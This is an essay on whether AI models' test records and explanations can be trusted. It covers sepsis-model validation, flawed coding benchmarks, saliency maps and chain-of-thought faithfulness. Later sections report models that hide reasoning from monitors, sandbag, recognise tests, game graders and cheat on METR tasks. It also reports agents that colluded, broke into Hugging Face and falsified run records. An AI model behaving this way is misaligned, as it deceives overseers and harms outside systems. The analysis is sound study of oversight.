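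They found a similar pattern in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. That test had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that chance alone was unlikely to explain the difference. When they compared two of the models more closely, both models' risk scores matched the true rates of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but one model's scores matched better than the other's for the new camera.

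These networks are old and small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how much today's models vary. The difficulty does not depend on size, though, and a larger image network in the study, with an accuracy of 86.2%, also had it. Rudin hoped that a large set of equally accurate models would contain one that people could understand. But with so many such models, a hospital may have bought any one of them, and it cannot tell which from the test result in the brochure.

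### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

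| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors were already giving prompt antibiotics to most of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 had not received them, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert could have helped. The researchers used an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

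In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases partly from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. That would improve its test results without giving clinicians a useful warning. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on a different definition. That is fair to Epic, but a hospital buying an early warning system needs to know how often it detects sepsis before clinicians do.

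The case also counts against treating wide adoption as evidence of reliability, as computational reliabilism does when it appeals to a history of use and the approval of experts. Grote and colleagues object that this appeal assumes the field already has sound standards for judging models. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before this evaluation, and each could have taken the others' use of it as evidence that it worked. A more readable type of model would not have prevented the problem, because this one was already a logistic regression, which is readable, but Epic kept it secret.

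### What later studies found

Epic released a new version in 2022. It stopped relying on some of the measures that had caused trouble, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. The best test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems as the model was running. For each system, they found the score at which an alert would catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

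| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the new one is a clear improvement. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 also held up this time. But Michigan could not have learned from them that it needed to set its alert threshold at 14 when Emory could set its own at 37. The researchers suspect that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital, and that it performs poorly on the complicated patients whom large referral hospitals treat.

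The 60% figure also excludes patients who already had sepsis by the end of the first hour, because Epic advises ignoring the model's scores during that hour if a blood count is not ready. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, though no system could have given much warning of sepsis in someone who arrived with it.

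The result can depend heavily on how the model is scored. In a Boston preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays without adjusting it to local patients. The AUC was 0.86 when they gave each stay a single score, as most studies do. It fell to 0.62 when they judged the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

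The usual method overstates the model's performance because it uses scores from different periods for different patients. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score from the whole stay, which is often just a few hours. Nurses receive alerts one at a time and don't know who will develop sepsis. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts so that nurses get fewer of them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

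The hourly figure should not replace the other one as the model's true accuracy. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, by a somewhat different method, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Unlike the Boston hospitals, the hospitals in their study had adjusted the model. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

### When the test is wrong

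Flaws in a test may also make a model's score too low or too high. SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to compare language models, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each candidate problem, and it was supposed to be free of errors.

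OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every other problem would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

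The audit found a second fault, which raised scores instead of lowering them. The problems and their solutions were public, and some were in the models' training data. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one original solution exactly. The two faults can combine, since a model that has memorized the solution can supply the name the hidden test requires. A high score may then reflect memorization more than skill. Grote and colleagues ask whether developers can test a model on unseen data at all if it has been trained on most of the internet.

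OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models failed because of bad tests, but the engineers also found that for 9.4% of the tasks the main problem was a test too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which would make models look better than they are.

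### Stress tests and monitoring

To address these problems, developers can test a model on cases unlike its training data. D'Amour and colleagues call these stress tests and describe several forms. Engineers could report the heart model's results separately for children, adults and people with pacemakers. They could add electrical noise to the traces or record new ones on another brand of monitor. They could also change something that should not matter in a single trace, such as its length, and check that the diagnosis stays the same. Any of these tests might expose a shortcut that raised the model's score on the ordinary test.

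These methods work only for differences that someone has thought of. The makers of the x-ray model could have cropped the pictures if they had suspected that the space above the shoulders mattered. The rule of three also applies to each group separately, so 30 error-free traces from people with pacemakers are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. A larger set of tests may not help if a model detects that it is being tested, as some language models do.

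Hospitals can look for the remaining problems by monitoring a model in use. They don't always need to know the right diagnosis to see that something has changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed up nurses' reports of too many sepsis alerts by counting the alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A sudden rise in alerts may mean that patients are sicker or that the model no longer suits them, and someone should find out which.

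Monitoring finds serious errors only after they have happened. If the heart model begins to miss a deadly rhythm in one patient in 1,000, a hospital must follow about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake, and by then the model may have harmed three of them.

Using the model can also distort the record. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study requires a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert leads a doctor to order them for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, the alert may count as correct. Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis had become more common since the new model came into use. It had not, but doctors might have ordered antibiotics and cultures for different patients without changing the total.

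### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model

Conformal prediction takes another approach. Instead of trying to show that a model is accurate, it lets the model give more than one answer when it is unsure, and guarantees how often the right answer will be among them. It works for any model, however opaque. For the heart model, the procedure might go like this:

1. Engineers set aside 999 traces with known diagnoses that they did not use in training.
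2. For each trace, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. They sort the 999 error scores and take the 900th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new patient, they work out the error score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct, and report every diagnosis at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee requires the 999 traces and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that all the orders in which the 1,000 could have arrived are equally likely. The error score for the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions from smallest to largest. It has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the smallest 900, so:

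P(the reported diagnoses include the correct one) ≥ 90%

A poor model will satisfy this requirement by often giving both "harmless" and "dangerous" as its answer. That is not much use as a diagnosis, but the doctor can tell from it that she should read the trace herself, which she could not tell from a single confident answer.

The 90% is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have a dangerous rhythm, the procedure could include the right answer for 95% of harmless cases and no dangerous ones, and still be right just over 90% of the time. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, but they need enough examples of each. With fewer than 999 dangerous traces, they could guarantee 99.9% for dangerous rhythms only by having the procedure report "dangerous" for everyone.

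Exchangeability is a slightly weaker form of the old assumption that new cases resemble the test cases. If the 999 traces came from adults and the next patient is a child, the guarantee does not apply to her. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to report a model's uncertainty accurately within a familiar population, but it does not protect against distribution shift.

### When a record supports knowledge

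Suppose the heart model has a good record and correctly tells the patient that her extra beats are harmless. Vandenburgh thinks that the model's reliability can justify her belief without making it knowledge, because she may be right only by luck, like the patient whom an impostor happened to diagnose correctly. A model can also have a good record for poor reasons. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time.

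He suggests that knowledge requires safety, meaning the belief could not easily have been wrong. More exactly, in situations close to the actual one where the patient would still believe her beats are harmless, they must really be harmless. If the model had relied on the brand of monitor, it would have given her the same answer even if her rhythm had been dangerous. Her belief would not be safe, although it was true.

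A reliabilist can accept much of this by specifying where a model has to be reliable. Grote and colleagues report the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process need only be reliable in a range of circumstances similar to the actual one, provided the range is wide enough that its success is not an accident. This seems right, and it explains why 99% overall accuracy can mislead. If all the errors are in patients with pacemakers, a patient without one may know her diagnosis from the model, but a patient with one does not, even if the model happens to be right about both.

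How closely the patient resembles the people in the test therefore matters more than how many people were tested. A record supports knowledge of her diagnosis if the model was almost always right about many patients like her, even when things that should not matter, such as the monitor or the hospital, varied among them. Deciding what should matter takes some knowledge of hearts, so a statistician could not do it from the test results alone.

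Vandenburgh also holds that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its answers are true, partly because they need knowledge before they can act or stop looking for more evidence. That is too strict for medicine. A doctor who thinks there is a 17% chance of a dangerous rhythm doesn't know that the patient has one, but he has an excellent reason to order another test. A model can give him that reason even if its record isn't good enough for him to know that its answers are true. But he should not send the patient home based on such a model's score alone.

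## Whether explanations show how a model reached its answer

A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the reasons behind it. If a model makes the diagnosis, the doctor might get a picture that highlights the important parts of the trace, a written argument, or a reading of the model's internal state. Any of these could look convincing without being faithful, that is, without showing what actually produced the answer.

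### Highlighted inputs

A saliency map colours the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each part would change the output. Engineers could calculate this for every voltage in a heart trace and highlight the ones with the largest effect.

The two small electrode networks from earlier show what a gradient can reveal. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.2, both networks output 0.8. If x₁ falls to 0.99, the difference network's output falls to 0.79, but the sum network's rises to 0.81. The gradients for the two electrodes are therefore:

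difference network: (1, −1)

sum network: (−1, −1)

The answers are the same, but the gradients correctly show that the networks respond to electrode 1 in opposite ways.

Some methods alter the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation works backwards from the output and replaces negative values with zero at each hidden unit. In the sum network, it discards the −2 that links h₂ to the output and gives (1, 1). A reader would conclude that a stronger signal from either electrode raises the output, when a stronger signal actually lowers it.

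Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a similar problem in image networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same throughout. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

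These maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model, produced very similar pictures. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input. Their maps of a bird still looked like a bird after much of the network had been randomized, although the plus and minus signs meant to show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer had become meaningless.

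Later work partly defended the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. This version seems fairer, because a picture of a single bird gives any method little else to highlight. But nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like, so passing shows only that a map depends on the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a necessary condition.

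Even a good map shows which parts of an input a model is sensitive to, but not why. If it highlights an extra beat, a cardiologist cannot tell whether the model responded to the beat's timing, its width or electrical noise on top of it. She would learn more from a map that highlighted something irrelevant. Such a map could have revealed that the chest x-ray model relied on the space above patients' shoulders.

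### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so these steps can influence the answer. But the earlier text also includes the question, and the model may get its answer directly from that. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore calls reasoning faithful only if the question influences the answer through the written steps.

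Researchers at Anthropic tested this in a 2025 study by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed their design on other models, in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

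According to Young's account of the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers in only 25% and 39% of cases, respectively. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so thoroughness was not a sign of faithfulness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old. Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, he found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

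DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he judged acknowledgement more generously, and that the model itself may have changed. The result also depended on who did the judging. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%:

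| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

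The keyword search and Claude's judgements disagree most about the professor hint. If the reasoning mentions the professor but then argues for C on other grounds, the keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement. Claude used a stricter test, which was whether the reasoning depended on the hint. These rates are useful for comparing models under one method, but none of them is a model's true rate of honesty.

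Most users see less than the judges did. By a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but their final answers did in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young infers that models suppress the information, though they may have left it out because the instructions asked them to select one answer. Either way, a patient who read only such an answer would not learn about the hint.

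Written reasoning may be more faithful on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Emmons and colleagues showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and links the effect to task difficulty. A model that can answer a question directly has little need for written steps, so tests on easy questions may underestimate how much the steps matter on hard ones.

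### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Safety researchers don't need a model's reasoning to be completely faithful, but they want it to be monitorable, so that someone who reads it can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks. The longer safety report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the fall as "substantial" and finds it across most lengths of output.

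These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide something, not what it does by default. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. But innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of innocent behaviour if the model could have produced the same reasoning while misbehaving. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

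Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more calculation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

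### Changing a model's internal state

Researchers can also look for the reasoning inside the network, then change it to see whether the answer changes as they expect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from Anthropic's models.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a list in the middle of the network would tend to make the model produce. For each layer, they calculated how small changes in the list would affect the final layer, and averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

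J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a table with an entry for each pair of numbers, one from each layer. To read a list, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the reading. They call this method the Jacobian lens. It uses gradients, as many saliency maps do, but the averaging removes effects specific to one text.

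They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using "spider", they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the list and left everything else unchanged. For example, 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would become 1 and 5. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

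Across the successful trials, the animal-type swaps typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model identified the animal before working out the answer. If the animal swap had worked because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

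On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are strong results, because a random change would hardly ever produce the expected answer, such as the right number of legs for an ant. When a swap failed, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the lens may have captured the concept badly.

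Another experiment shows why researchers need to change a concept, not just read it, to learn whether the model's answer depends on it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so that task didn't depend on the concept.

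Most of the computation remains unexplained. The patterns that the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. They had far more influence on the hidden-step questions than the rest did, so this figure does not measure how much of the reasoning is hidden. But the model can write fluently and break lines at the right width without relying on them. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express, and finds little in the first third of the layers.

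The same work offers some support for written reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model did much worse on maths problems when it had to answer immediately than when it wrote out the steps. They think the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use similar readings to train a program that detects unfaithful reasoning, though such a program needs reliable examples to learn from.

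This lens would be little use on the heart model, whose only outputs are a few diagnoses. Engineers would have to find its concepts another way, perhaps by comparing its internal numbers for traces with and without early beats. They could then add or remove the difference and see whether the diagnosis changed.

### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a human version of the hint test in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right as the best almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer a likely reason for a choice from general ideas about what causes such choices, rather than by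 observing their own thinking.

A doctor's account of how he reached a diagnosis may be unfaithful in the same way, which supports the complaint about double standards. But this only lowers our opinion of the doctor's explanation, without giving the patient any new reason to believe the model's.

A doctor can say what would change his mind, but a model's written reasons are not a reliable guide to what would change its answer unless someone has checked that the answer changes when those reasons no longer hold. This is easier to check in a model than in a person, because engineers can repeat a question thousands of times with one detail altered, while a person would remember their first answer.

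### How explanations affect the people who read them

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's written reasoning encourages people to believe that the model understands. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like a person thinking. Readers who also believe that computers are objective or superior may defer to what looks like an expert's judgement.

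Lack and colleagues' paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and they describe the evidence from everyday use as largely anecdotal. They cite medical studies of related effects. In one, clinicians often failed to notice that explanations contradicted each other, and when an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some said "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople given explanations became more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. They also cite work by Ding and colleagues in which supporting material increased trust even when it was random.

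These studies are fairly good evidence that explanations can increase reliance on a model without making people better at spotting its mistakes. They are weaker evidence that people rely on the model because they think it understands, since someone may follow a recommendation without having a view on whether it does. The patient faces the same danger that Guerrero saw in well-coached experts.

Lack and colleagues would discourage developers from asking models to give users reasons at all. That seems sensible for patients who cannot assess the reasons, but it would deprive cardiologists of arguments they could check.

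### What an explanation can justify

Explanations are most useful for finding errors, because one clear sign of a bad reason can justify an investigation. The absence of such a sign is much weaker evidence that the reasons were good. Suppose that hints sway 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, and that its reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. A reader who sets aside the 50 answers with a mention is left with 950, of which hints swayed 150, so the risk has fallen only from 20% to about 16%. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 90% of the swayed answers, the remaining risk would be about 2%. Developers would have to measure the rate of mentions again for each new model, since Astra shows that monitoring can get harder.

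An explanation can justify a single answer without being faithful, if the reader can check it. Suppose a language model writes that a patient's extra heartbeats are early and wide, and lack the small wave that normally comes before a beat. A cardiologist who finds these features in the trace has good grounds for diagnosing premature ventricular contractions, even if the model relied on something else. The patient can't check the features, so she has to take the explanation on trust, just like the diagnosis. A saliency map gives even the cardiologist less to check, because it highlights part of the trace but contains no claim about it. Changing the model's internal state can show that an answer depended on a certain concept, but someone still has to know whether that concept was the right one to use.

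A faithful explanation of one diagnosis shows nothing about the next, so vouching for a model takes much more. Engineers would need to change concepts such as "early beat" in thousands of traces and confirm that the diagnosis changed as cardiologists expected. Before a hospital bought a different brand of monitor, these tests could reveal that the model depended on the brand. They would also partly satisfy people who think somebody must be able to assess a model's reasons before anyone believes it. But Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps failed at least 30% of the time on short factual questions, so engineers cannot yet use such methods to vouch for a model that makes medical decisions.

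## Whether a model behaves in use as it does under test

Hardwig pointed out that a patient who takes her doctor's word relies on his honesty as well as his competence. Anyone who relies on a model's test results similarly assumes that its behaviour under test is a fair sample of its behaviour in use. A hospital inspector makes the same assumption when she counts how often doctors wash their hands. If they wash more often when they see her, her count will overstate how often they wash during the rest of the year.

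This is less of a concern for the heart model, which receives only voltages, so a test trace can look just like any other. A language model receives instructions, documents and responses from other programs, and any of these can reveal that it is being tested. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model's output or internal states show that it has recognised a test.

Recognition alone does not spoil a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests. Then:

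misbehaviour under test = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

misbehaviour in use = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%

The test misses more than half of the problem. If the cases are otherwise alike, the gap of 2.8 points is the product of two differences:

gap = (0.8 − 0.1) × (5% − 1%)

The first difference measures how well the model distinguishes tests from real use, and the second measures how much its behaviour depends on that distinction. If either is zero, the test correctly shows how the model behaves in use. Researchers have published much more about the first than about the second.

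### How training can reward attention to the grader

A model can come to behave differently under test without intending to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the calculations that led to high scores. Suppose a model can properly solve 700 of 1,000 training tasks. On another 200, a shortcut would pass the grader without completing the task. On the remaining 100, the grader would catch the shortcut and deduct a point.

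| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Never takes a shortcut | 700 |
| Takes a shortcut on every task it cannot solve | 700 + 200 − 100 = 800 |
| Takes a shortcut only where the grader would miss it | 700 + 200 = 900 |

Training therefore tends to favour calculations that track what the grader checks. The chest x-ray model learned to use the space above patients' shoulders for much the same reason.

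OpenAI described a real case in March 2026, in an analysis of how it had trained its model o3. The company uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario of its task. The main figures come from a study that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers tested the conduct of versions of o3 from different points in reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had an impossible programming job and could falsely claim to have finished it.

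The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in a test of its conduct rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. That share stayed at zero on tests of ability, but broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

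Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, the model learned that a high score would stop OpenAI from releasing it, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. It reasoned about the test more as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would stop the release, they found no such increase.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used other software to carry out a task.

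Needham's team chose five questions for their performance and cost with GPT-4.1, then put them to every model. Li and colleagues found that this could understate another model's ability to recognise a test by up to 0.08 in AUC. They instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that called it a test. On 746 transcripts, the AUCs of 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models they tested, the newest model did best.

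These figures show what models can do when asked, which is probably more than they do unprompted. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. They were also flawed because every judging model tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more realistic than others.

Developers also check whether models recognize tests without being asked, and report the results in the system cards they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being under test significantly more often than earlier models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, that model does not always say when it is aware of a test. In Apollo's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of a conduct test in 16% of samples, according to Forkast, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because written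 reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer, so the model may have noticed fewer tests, or noticed them and written less about it.

Anthropic now also looks inside its models for signs that they are aware of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a judging program scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of this awareness were connected to something the model chose to do. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in a post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, who complains that the model card has little information on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because the 43% could include choices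 that nobody would object to.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model that attends to the grader can also make a test of ability unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

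METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

To see why, suppose that ten tasks would each take a person 20 hours, and that a model solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. The table shows how each scoring rule would treat them, next to METR's actual estimates:

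| Treatment of cheating | Success in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 4 of 6 (67%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In the invented example, the 50% point is below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR's results to a scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

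METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is its standard rule, but the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and puts the estimate far outside the range where METR's tasks are reliable. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval is so wide. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

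METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That was a sensible use of the evidence, though a model that cheats on METR's tasks may have cheated on some of the other tests too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A few weeks later, in July 2026, agents' attention to a scorer led to harm outside the test. OpenAI was running the agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three work for METR and the other for Redwood Research,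 an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so no proper solution could pass. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In their reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would check the record of each run to see whether the agent had used the intended method.

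At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in altering these records. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a false entry also misleads people who use the records to find out what a model did.

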